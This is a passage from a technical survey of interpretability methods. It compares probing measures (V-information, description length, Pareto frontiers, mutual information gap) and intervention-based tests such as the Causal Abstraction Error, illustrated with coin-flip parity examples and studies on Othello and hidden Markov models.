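Hewitt and colleagues applied both measures to ELMo, with its embedding layer as the baseline. That layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For coarse parts of speech, subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer above the embeddings and 0.16 for the second. The conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so about half of the second layer's apparent deficit relative to the first was information the embeddings already supplied. In RoBERTa, a newer model with twelve layers above its embeddings, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional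 scores showed that the part missing from the embeddings persists much deeper.

The measure also shows how much of a score comes from a crude feature. In a dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech, Zhang and colleagues found 0.649 bits of usable information about the label in the whole tweet and 0.563 bits in its offensive words alone, so the rest of the tweet added less than 0.1 bits.

Conditioning on the raw input X makes sense only when V is restricted. If V includes every decoder, the score is I(T;Y|X), which is zero for any layer because T is computed from X. If V is logistic regression, the eleven threshold units score 1 bit for the parity, as we want. But no layer can score above zero for the majority, not even the threshold unit that outputs only the majority. A score of zero means that the layer made the variable no easier for V to read, but the layer may still have isolated it.

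A conditional score can also be high for a layer that contains no information about Y. Suppose the simulator's observation B is Y plus heavy noise, and a unit T encodes only the noise. T is independent of Y, but a linear decoder given both B and T can subtract the noise and recover Y exactly. The experimenter should therefore report the unconditional score as well.

### Expressing a variable and learning it

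V-information assumes unlimited examples, so it shows whether a decoder in V can express the relationship between T and Y, but not how easily a decoder can learn it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both at once. In their setup, Alice knows the activations and the labels, while Bob knows only the activations. The score is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to reconstruct every label.

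In their online code, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same decoder on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after each block until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their activations),

where pᵢ is the decoder trained on the first i blocks. A variable that a decoder can learn from a few examples has a short code. Their other method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the decoder's weights and adds the bits needed for the labels given that decoder.

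They repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with a large nonlinear decoder. On ELMo's embedding layer, accuracy was 96.3% for random tags and 93.7% for real parts of speech. But the code for the random tags was longer, at 267 kilobits against 163 with the variational method and 302 against 173 with the online method. Across ten decoder settings for this layer, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight, while ranking them by code length gave the right order in all ten. The variational method also removes unnecessary units from the decoder during training. The decoders for real tags ended with 33 to 75 units in each of their last two layers, and those for random tags ended with 137 to 481.

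Description length separates the original flips from the scrambled ones even when V contains every lookup table. A learner that can only memorise needs 1 bit for the label of each code it has not seen and none for a repeat, so encoding the majority labels of 1,000 random scrambled examples takes about 790 bits. With the original flips, a learner that tries counting heads early needs only a few bits.

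The ranking of two representations can depend on how many examples the experimenter uses. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a parity example. In a version with eleven coin flips, Y is the parity of the flips. One representation is a report of Y that is right 90% of the time. The other is the raw flips, read by a learner that knows only that Y is the parity of some subset of them.

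Each labelled example gives that learner one linear equation, modulo 2, about which flips belong to the subset. The learner uses 1 bit for each of eleven independent equations and then predicts perfectly, so its code never exceeds 11 bits. The code based on the unreliable report grows by 0.47 bits with every example, so it is the shorter of the two for up to 23 examples and the longer one after that.

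Whitney and colleagues propose fixing an acceptable loss ε and asking how many examples a learner needs to reach it. With ε at 0.1 bits, a learner needs about 14 examples when given the raw flips, and no number is enough when it is given the unreliable report.

The same parity shows the difference between expressing a function and learning it. Logistic regression on the raw flips cannot express the parity. A lookup table can, but it needs about 17,000 random examples to see every sequence, while the learner that solves linear equations usually needs about 13. All three are reasonable decoders, but a score that omits the sample size would not distinguish the last two.

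Description length also depends on a prior belief about which decoders are simple. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues warn in *Pareto Probing* (2020) that an experimenter can always choose the prior to favour particular decoders.

### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* instead reports the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The experimenter trains many decoders and plots the accuracy of each against its complexity. The decoders that no other decoder beats on both form the Pareto frontier. The area under this frontier, over a fixed range of complexity, is called the Pareto hypervolume and summarises the trade-off in one number.

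For the majority of the eleven flips, let complexity be the number of coordinates that a vote may use:

| Coordinates used | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flips | 62.3% | 69.1% | 75.0% | 80.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Sorted code | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Comparing the two codes only at 11 coordinates would not show the difference between them, and comparing them only at one coordinate would not show that the original flips determine the majority.

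Pimentel and colleagues used the nuclear norm as one measure of the complexity of linear decoders of language. This norm is the sum of the weight matrix's singular values and roughly measures the matrix's size. With only the simplest decoders of parts of speech, the best representation was one that merely identified the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, such word identifiers and fastText beat BERT at every level of complexity. The task was too easy for BERT's use of context to be necessary, since looking up each word in the training data was 86% accurate in English.

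They therefore tried a harder task, reconstructing the grammatical structure of whole sentences. They measured a decoder's complexity by how well it could memorise shuffled labels. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for word identifiers. In Marathi, fastText still scored slightly higher than BERT.

Different measures of decoder complexity can give different frontiers, and Pimentel and colleagues call the choice of measure a very open problem. The nuclear norm, for example, depends on the scale of the activations. If a layer's activations double, a linear decoder needs weights only half as large, so the layer seems easier to read even though nothing else has changed.

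Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, developed a similar score for data whose underlying factors are known, which is the designer's situation. They plot a decoder's loss against its capacity κ and define explicitness as

E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)].

A is the area between the curve and its lowest loss, ℓ_b is the loss of a baseline guess, and ℓ* is the best possible loss. E is 1 if the weakest decoder reaches the lowest loss, and 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ* as capacity grows. With the error rate as the loss, the original flips in the table have A = 2.12 and E = 0.15, while the sorted code has E = 1. If capacity instead means the number of hidden units added to a linear decoder, the original flips also have E = 1.

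A layer of pure noise also gets an E of 1, because no decoder does better on it than the weakest one. Eastwood and colleagues therefore report E alongside informativeness, which is 1 minus the lowest loss any decoder reaches.

They tested the score on about a million photographs of a robot arm, with seven known factors such as the object's colour and the arm's rotation. A linear mixture of the true factors scored 1.0 with neural-network decoders but 0.72 with random forests, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. In another experiment, E computed with neural-network decoders correlated at 0.96 with how well linear decoders performed on new tasks.

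The comparison with raw pixels was less reassuring because, with neural-network decoders, they had a higher E (0.82) than a variational autoencoder (VAE), which had learned to compress the photographs into ten numbers (0.71). Eastwood and colleagues explain that a larger representation gives even a linear decoder more parameters. Raw pixels are the baseline a designer most needs, but their ranking with neural-network decoders changed when the capacity scale was switched from logarithmic to linear. The switch had little effect on the other rankings.

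### Choosing the family by symmetry

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the decoder family V from the network. Suppose two networks each compute their output scores by a linear map from the final layer. If they always give the same scores, then under mild conditions one network's final activations are an invertible linear re-encoding of the other's. If the output map may also add constants, the re-encoding can include a shift, which makes it affine. A fair test should not favour either network, so V should stay the same under any affine re-encoding of the activations.

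Lee and Kondor prove that the only decoder families that meet this requirement with finitely many adjustable parameters are those made up of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear decoders are the degree-1 case. On a task about agreement between tokens in the Pythia language models, simple degree-2 decoders beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 points on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100.

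Their argument for the symmetry covers the final layer, and other layers may have other symmetries. The theorem also does not determine what degree the decoder should have. For example, a decoder of degree 11 fully recovers the parity of the raw flips, but one of degree 10 recovers nothing about it.

Experimenters who intervene on a network instead of only reading from it must still choose how complex a map to allow. They can propose an algorithm that the network might carry out and a map that locates the algorithm's variables in the activations. They then replace a variable's value with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the maps can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In their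 experiments, nonlinear maps reached 100% agreement on a language task even in models with random weights. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the map needed was therefore more informative than the success rate.

Recent studies often check whether their conclusions hold with a different decoder. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones but showed the same differences between models and layers. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026), a linear probe on a vision model did worse on intense cases than on moderate ones. Two stronger probes, one of them a small transformer, showed the same decline, which makes it less likely that the linear probe was too weak. A failure of linear probes alone would be weaker evidence. *A Survey on the Linear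 Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that nonlinear probes have recovered syntactic structure more accurately than linear ones in several languages.

### Scoring single units

An experimenter can also limit what the decoder reads. The mutual information gap of Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, measures each unit's mutual information with Y separately. If T₁ is the unit with the highest score and T₂ the runner-up, the gap for Y is

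[I(T₁;Y) − I(T₂;Y)] / H(Y),

and the full metric averages this over all the known factors. It lies between 0 and 1.

Reading one unit at a time makes the score depend on how the layer encodes the variables. Suppose a and b are independent fair coins with values +1 and −1. If one unit stores a and another stores b, the gap is 1 for each coin. If the units store a + b and a − b instead, each unit has 0.5 bits of mutual information with each coin, so both gaps are zero. The whole layer determines a and b in both cases, so I(T;Y) is always 1 bit for each coin. Chen and colleagues intend this penalty because they want each factor to have its own unit.

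Mutual information is also easier to estimate for one unit at a time. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses 20 bins per unit and 10,000 samples. If Y is a yes-or-no variable independent of the unit, the estimate would be too high by about 0.001 nats on average. Binning ten units together can give an estimate of a full bit (0.69 nats) even when the units carry no information about Y.

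The gap misses any variable that the network spreads over several units. It is zero for the majority in the original flips, although a linear decoder reads the majority perfectly. The gap also shrinks when other units carry information about the variable. Of the eleven threshold units that encode the number of heads, the sixth is exactly the majority, but the fifth and seventh each carry 0.35 bits of information about it, so the gap is only 0.65.

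Even a single unit can hold too much information. If a layer consists of a constant unit and the untrained tanh unit that gives all 2,048 sequences different outputs, the exact gap is 1 for the majority, the parity and every other yes-or-no variable of the flips. Adding another random tanh unit reduces every gap to zero. *FAVAE* (2019) describes a similar problem in practice, where the gap became large because one latent unit had collected all the factors. Binning or noise limits the information a unit can hold, but the score then depends on the bin width or the amount of noise. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) computes the gap for both the average values of a network's latent units and their noisy samples, and finds it lower for the samples.

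### A procedure for the designer

The designer of a simulated environment can combine these measures as follows.

1. Before looking at any activations, fix V, the measure of complexity and the number of training examples. Choose V for a reason outside the experiment, such as the kind of map that the network's next layer applies.
2. Train decoders over a range of strengths, for example one unit at a time, linear, quadratic and a small neural network. Score each on fresh samples from the simulator, and report the whole curve, including how accuracy grows with the number of examples.
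3. Train the same decoders on the raw input X. If a weak decoder reads Y from X as well as from T, its success on T is no evidence that the network made Y easier to read. Where X has many more coordinates than T, compare decoders with similar numbers of parameters too, and report the conditional score given X.
4. Repeat the measurement on several networks of the same architecture with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this control for language models. Random layers can make a variable easier to read without any training, so credit training only with what exceeds their scores.
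5. Add a control task whose random labels depend on the most likely shortcut, such as the time step in the simulation. If a decoder learns these labels nearly as well as Y, rely on the weaker decoders.

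## Experiments where the true variable is known

A designer still needs evidence that the scores from the procedure above separate right claims from wrong ones, and that evidence has to come from systems whose workings are undisputed. Some researchers have built such systems by hand and then deliberately introduced errors into the correct explanation. Others have trained networks on simulated data and compared them with untrained copies.

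### Explanations broken on purpose

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) covers ten simulated systems, including a gas of 128 particles, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a two-bit adding circuit, the MOS 6502 processor, and a transformer compiled from a known sorting program. Each system comes with an agreed high-level explanation, such as the ideal gas law, and a hand-built map from low-level quantities to the explanation's variables. The paper also includes broken versions of each system, made for example by reversing a rule or fixing one bit of the processor at zero.

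They ran more than thirty measures on the intact and broken pairs, scaling each so that 0 means no error and 1 means the largest error. A good measure had to give at most 0.10 to an intact pair and at least 0.15 to a broken one. Measures based on interventions came closest to meeting this standard. The information bottleneck did badly because it assigned high errors even to correct explanations.

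The formula they used for the bottleneck shows how this can happen:

error = [I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) + β H(Y)] / [H(X) + β H(Y)].

The explanation for the gene network is that a target gene is on exactly when a neighbouring cell sends a signal, so H(X) = H(Y). A perfect T then has I(X;T) = I(T;Y) = H(Y), and its error is 1/(1 + β), which exceeds 0.10 unless β is at least 9. The bottleneck penalises an explanation for keeping information about the input, even when the system passes that information on.

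Probing accuracy, the score of a linear decoder trained to read the explanation's variables from the system's internal state, fails in other ways. In this set-up, every sample from a system with continuous variables had the same label, so the decoder always got the top score. In one broken version of the adding circuit, the explanation inverts a carry bit and then corrects for it downstream. A decoder can read a bit as easily as its inverse, and the mutual information is the same for both.

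Méloux and colleagues then designed six small tests, each with a fault that is difficult or impossible to detect through ordinary observation. No observational or information-theoretic measure, including probing and the bottleneck, detected all six faults. The table shows how three intervention measures performed.

| Fault in the explanation | Interchange accuracy | CAE without the check on unmapped variables | CAE |
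|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a hidden resource that affects the prey | missed | missed | caught |
| Leaves out a dormant backup path to the output | missed | missed | caught |
| Gives an intermediate variable the wrong value | missed | caught | caught |
| Treats a by-product as a cause of the output | caught | caught | caught |
| Is wrong only about states that never occur naturally | caught | caught | caught |
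| Treats a real cause as a by-product | missed | caught | caught |

The by-product test is the closest to the designer's problem. An input x produces m = 2x + 1 and, separately, y = 3x + 2. The faulty explanation is that y comes from m, as y = 1.5m + 0.5. This rule always gives the right answer because each of the three quantities determines the other two. For the same reason, the mutual information between any two of them is at its maximum whichever explanation is true. Only changing m by hand reveals the fault, because y stays the same. Likewise, a layer can fully encode a ground-truth variable that has no effect on the network's output.

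### The Causal Abstraction Error

The measure that caught all six faults is the Causal Abstraction Error, or CAE, which Méloux and colleagues introduce. It takes three things as given: a system, an explanation, and a map between their variables. To compute it, an experimenter repeats these steps:

1. Choose one or more variables of the explanation at random and set them to random values.
2. Set the corresponding low-level quantities in the system to values that the map translates into the chosen ones.
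3. Run both, translate the system's output with the map, and record the difference between the two outputs.

The CAE is the average difference. A second version starts from random low-level changes and translates them upwards.

Interchange intervention accuracy, an older measure from neural network research, is the success rate of the swaps described earlier, which copy an internal value from one input's run into another's. In the third test, the system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and then ⅔m + 3. If m is copied from a run with x = 5, both output 13, because each uses its own value of m (10 in the system and 15 in the explanation). CAE instead sets m to the same number in both. With m = 6, the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7.

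Whether this is a real fault depends on the map. If the map multiplied the system's m by 1.5, the explanation would be correct. Mutual information doesn't distinguish 2x from 3x, which earlier seemed a reason to use it. CAE, however, requires the experimenter to state the conversion.

The check on unmapped variables assigns random values to the parts of the system that an explanation leaves out, while keeping the explanation the same. In the backup-path test, the output is on if m is on, or if exactly one of two other bits, a and b, is on. Normally a and b are both off, so the explanation that the output copies m is always right. When the check sets a and b by fair coin flips, they differ half the time, and the output is then on even when m is off. Without this check, CAE never changes a or b and gives the faulty explanation an error of zero.

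About 30 random interventions were usually enough to show that an explanation was wrong. The gas required more interventions because its measurements are noisy. The number needed depends mainly on how often the explanation fails, so an error that affects one input in a thousand takes thousands of interventions to find.

CAE also shows the range over which an explanation holds. At low density, the ideal gas law had a CAE of 0.02 when predicting pressure from volume and temperature. The error rose as the gas became denser, and was close to 1 above a density of 0.45 (in the simulation's units). Before using temperature as the ground-truth variable for a simulated gas, a designer should therefore check that the simulation is in a range where temperature affects pressure as the law predicts.

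This benchmark supports intervention measures less strongly than the table suggests. Its makers chose six faults that causal measures should catch and other measures should miss, so mutual information fails there almost by definition. In most of the ten systems, the check on unmapped variables has nothing to perturb, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the first two small tests. The researchers also wrote every map by hand, knowing how the system works, and nobody has such a map for a trained network.

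### Hidden states and beliefs

With trained networks, we can also ask what training contributed. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with four hidden states. At each step, the current state emits a visible symbol, and the model then moves to its next state with fixed probabilities. The transformer sees only the symbols and learns to predict the next one.

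The hidden state is a poor ground-truth variable for this experiment. Even an ideal observer who knows all the probabilities can identify it only 56% of the time in the easy setting, 52% in the medium one and 38% in the hard one, so I(X;Y) is well below H(Y). The ideal observer's belief, which is the probability of each state given the symbols so far, is a better choice because the symbols determine it exactly and an ideal predictor needs nothing else.

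The observer updates the belief by multiplying each state's probability by the chance that the state emits the symbol just seen, rescaling the results to add up to 1, and then applying the transition probabilities. Suppose all four states start at 25% and the first symbol appears. In the easy setting, state 1 emits that symbol 78% of the time and the others emit it 3%, 3% and 10% of the time, so the probability that the symbol came from state 1 rises to 83%. After the transition, the belief for the next step is 61%, 22%, 14% and 3%. In the hard setting, the four states emit similar symbols, and the same observation raises the probability of state 1 to only 35%.

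Five random seeds in each setting gave 15 runs. Every network trained until its predictions were within 0.02 nats per symbol of the ideal observer's. X then fitted a linear decoder to read the belief from the activations. The error in the table is the average divergence, in nats, between the true belief and the decoder's estimate of it.

| Setting | R², trained | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Error, last four symbols only |
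|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.777 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

(The errors are smallest in the hard setting because beliefs there hardly vary.)

The R² of 0.925 is weak evidence of recovery because the untrained networks did about as well, and a decoder that saw only the last four symbols did better than both the trained and untrained networks. The belief in these processes depends mostly on recent symbols, and even random attention layers pass recent symbols on in a form that a linear decoder can use. This result fits the earlier theorem that untrained transformers keep their input, and also shows that they can keep it in an accessible form.

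### Transitions and swaps

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* next tested whether the activations fall into four groups that behave like the four states. It sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a state using labelled examples, and then kept the clusters and their matches fixed. On new sequences, it counted how often each cluster followed each other one and compared these frequencies with the true transition probabilities. Smaller differences mean better recovery.

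| Setting | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

The easy setting showed the largest improvement over shuffled clusters, but the untrained network did as well there, because the symbols reveal the state so clearly that any layer containing them will form the right clusters. In the hard setting, no network's clusters did better than shuffled ones. Training made a difference only in the medium setting, where the trained network did better than the untrained one for all five seeds. This is modest evidence, given so few runs and such small networks. A second set of transition probabilities gave the same decline from easy to hard.

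X also tested two interventions on the trained networks. The first replaced an activation vector with one from another sequence, taken from either the same cluster or a different one, and measured how much the output changed. The second replaced the vector with the centre of a chosen state's cluster and compared the output with the symbols that state emits. All figures are divergences in nats.

| Setting | Swap within a cluster | Swap between clusters | Distance from target, no change | Right centre | Wrong centre |
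|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.009 | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

The swaps are weaker evidence than they look. Clustering groups nearby vectors, and the network's output changes smoothly with its activations, so a swap within a cluster would usually change the output less even if the clusters were unrelated to hidden states. Forcing a chosen state is a stricter test because the target comes from the simulator. In the easy and medium settings, only the right centre moved the output towards the target. In the hard setting, the wrong centre helped as much as the right one, so the gain did not depend on which state X chose.

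### Othello boards and belief geometry

The best-known case in which training clearly adds something comes from Othello, a two-player game with black and white discs on a 64-square board. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The moves determine the board, so the activations of an injective network have the maximum mutual information with the board even before training. But a small nonlinear decoder misread 26.2% of squares from an untrained network's activations and only 1.7% from a trained network's. When the researchers edited the activations so that the decoder read a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that board.

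Linear decoders at first seemed to fail, with error rates of around 20% even on the trained network. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that these decoders had been trained to predict the wrong variable. The network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and a linear decoder can recover that almost perfectly. Suppose a unit outputs +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". An output of +1 then means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's turns. Across all turns, the unit is nearly uncorrelated with colour, so a linear decoder trained to predict colour from it extracts almost nothing, as with the parity of the flips. Adam Karvonen later found that a network trained on chess games also represents the board linearly, along with an estimate of the players' skill.

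The Othello dispute bears on how strong a decoder to allow. A nonlinear decoder succeeded there because it could combine whose turn it was with whether a disc belonged to the player to move. A designer might mistake that success for evidence that the network stores the board in a complicated way. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a nonlinearly represented variable that plays a causal role in a pretrained large language model. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations, however, so networks tend to represent variables linearly, but not always.

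In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues found stronger evidence for beliefs than the case above. They trained transformers on a process with three hidden states. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise in their process form a fractal pattern. A linear map from the activations reproduced this pattern, which became sharper as training went on. This may not conflict with the findings of *Markovian Circuit Tracing*. How much can be decoded from an untrained network depends on how quickly the process makes old symbols irrelevant, and in that paper's processes the last four symbols were enough. Before training a network, a designer can fit a decoder to the last few observations and choose a different environment if the decoder already recovers Y.

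### Reading single factors

Even a representation that passes these tests may mix the true variables. Klindt and colleagues showed that LeJEPA, a method that trains a network to predict its own representation of the next observation, can recover the variables of a simulated world up to a linear map. Their proof assumes that the variables are Gaussian, and such variables have the same joint distribution after any rotation. If one unit stores (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and another stores (z₁ − z₂)/√2, neither isolates a variable, as in the earlier example of the sum and difference of two coins.

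In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) use the observations to undo the rotation. Suppose z₁ affects pixels 1 and 2, and z₂ affects pixel 3, for a total of three dependencies. After the rotation, each unit affects all three pixels, for a total of six. They prove that the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers every variable, up to sign and order, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels and the effects don't cancel by coincidence. The method needs no labels and works on an already trained network.

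The first condition is mild in some environments and false in others. The horizontal and vertical positions of a bouncing ball probably affect the same pixels, all those the ball can reach, in which case the theorem does not show that the two can be separated. Where the condition holds, the designer can isolate the variables without using Y, so the later comparison with Y is a fair test.

### A parity that the network never computes

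Mutual information does not show whether a network uses a variable. Interventions seem to test this, but the experimenter must first find the variable in the network, usually by training an alignment map. An alignment map is an invertible re-encoding of a layer in which one part is supposed to hold the variable. The experimenter swaps that part between two inputs, converts the result back to the layer's original encoding, and runs the rest of the network.

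Suppose a layer stores the eleven flips, one per unit, and the rest of the network counts heads and outputs the majority. A researcher wrongly claims that the network computes the parity first. In the proposed algorithm, P is the parity of the number of heads, and Q records whether exactly one of "the number of heads is odd" and "heads are in the majority" is true. P and Q together determine the majority, so the algorithm always gives the right answer.

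An invertible re-encoding of the layer consists of the parity and ten bits that record whether each of the first ten flips matches the eleventh. Reversing all eleven flips leaves the ten bits unchanged. It reverses both the parity and the majority, so it leaves Q unchanged too. The ten bits therefore determine Q.

To intervene on P, the researcher replaces the parity with that of another input. If the two parities differ, converting back gives the original sequence with every flip reversed. The network counts the heads and outputs the opposite majority, as the algorithm predicts. Swapping the ten bits also produces the predicted output. The claim therefore passes every interchange test with 100% accuracy, although the network only counts heads. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) notes more generally that agreement under interventions does not show where the low-level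 system represents each variable.

### Any network, any algorithm

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues mentioned earlier, that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm for its task, rests on five assumptions:

- there are at most countably many inputs, as with text
- every layer is injective
- at every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output
- the network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with a unit to spare in each layer
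- the network solves the task

Because the layer is injective, the map can label each activation vector with the value that the algorithm's variable takes on the input that produced it. A swap usually produces a combination of labels that no real input has. The map can send this combination to any vector, and by the third assumption some vector produces the output that the algorithm predicts. The injectivity that makes a high I(T;Y) uninformative therefore makes unrestricted intervention tests uninformative too.

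The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. In their main task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to output whether the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. With rotations as alignment maps, interchange accuracy for this algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer used those two variables there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. A network with random weights reached more than 80%.

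The language task that gave perfect scores on random weights was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps also matched models with 31 and 70 million parameters to the algorithm, although these models never learned the task. The fifth assumption is therefore not necessary in practice.

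The maps' accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm whose variable is a copy of the first vector. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small. On the language task, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that did not appear in the training sentences, so the successful map had apparently learned facts about particular names.

### Restricting the map

Restricting the map makes interventions informative again. In CAE, each unit may belong to only one variable. This rules out the parity map, because the parity needs all eleven flips and leaves none for Q. It also rules out any variable that a network spreads over shared units, so researchers more often allow rotations or other linear maps. No linear map can isolate the parity of the flips. In the language task, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy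 roughly followed the model's improvement at the task, so the untrained control works as it should under this restriction.

Linear maps can also make a variable appear to control a model's output when the model doesn't use it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra unit g that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and that has no connection to later layers. Another direction, n, controls the verb, so that the model writes "are" if n is positive and "is" if it is negative. In two singular sentences, one about a man and one about a woman, n is −0.5. If an experimenter replaces (g + n)/√2 in the man's sentence with its value from the woman's and leaves (n − g)/√2 alone, n rises to 0.5 and the model writes "are". Gender now appears to control the verb, although the model never uses g, because the rotation mixed g with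 n.

They call such a result a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and large models have many of both. In their experiments, the standard method for learning linear alignment maps found parasite features in both word agreement and two-digit addition. High interchange accuracy with a linear map is therefore necessary but not sufficient for claiming that a network uses a variable.

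In the gender example, an experimenter can partially check the result using the original units. Changing g alone has no effect on the verb, and changing n alone has the whole effect, so the experimenter can split the learned direction into the part that distinguishes inputs and the part that changes the output, and see that they are separate. This is harder in a real network, where no unit is completely disconnected and Sutter and colleagues consider the independence of two directions difficult to define.

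Given the failure on new names, an experimenter with a simulator can also train the alignment map on one part of the environment, such as a gas in a small box, and run the interventions on another, such as a larger box with more particles. Running the same test on networks with random weights shows how much of the success comes from the map. Neither check would expose the parity map in the coin-flip example, because that map is a fixed rule that works for every sequence and needs no training. The objection to the parity map is that it makes the layer's encoding more complicated than counting heads requires, a judgement that agreement scores don't include.
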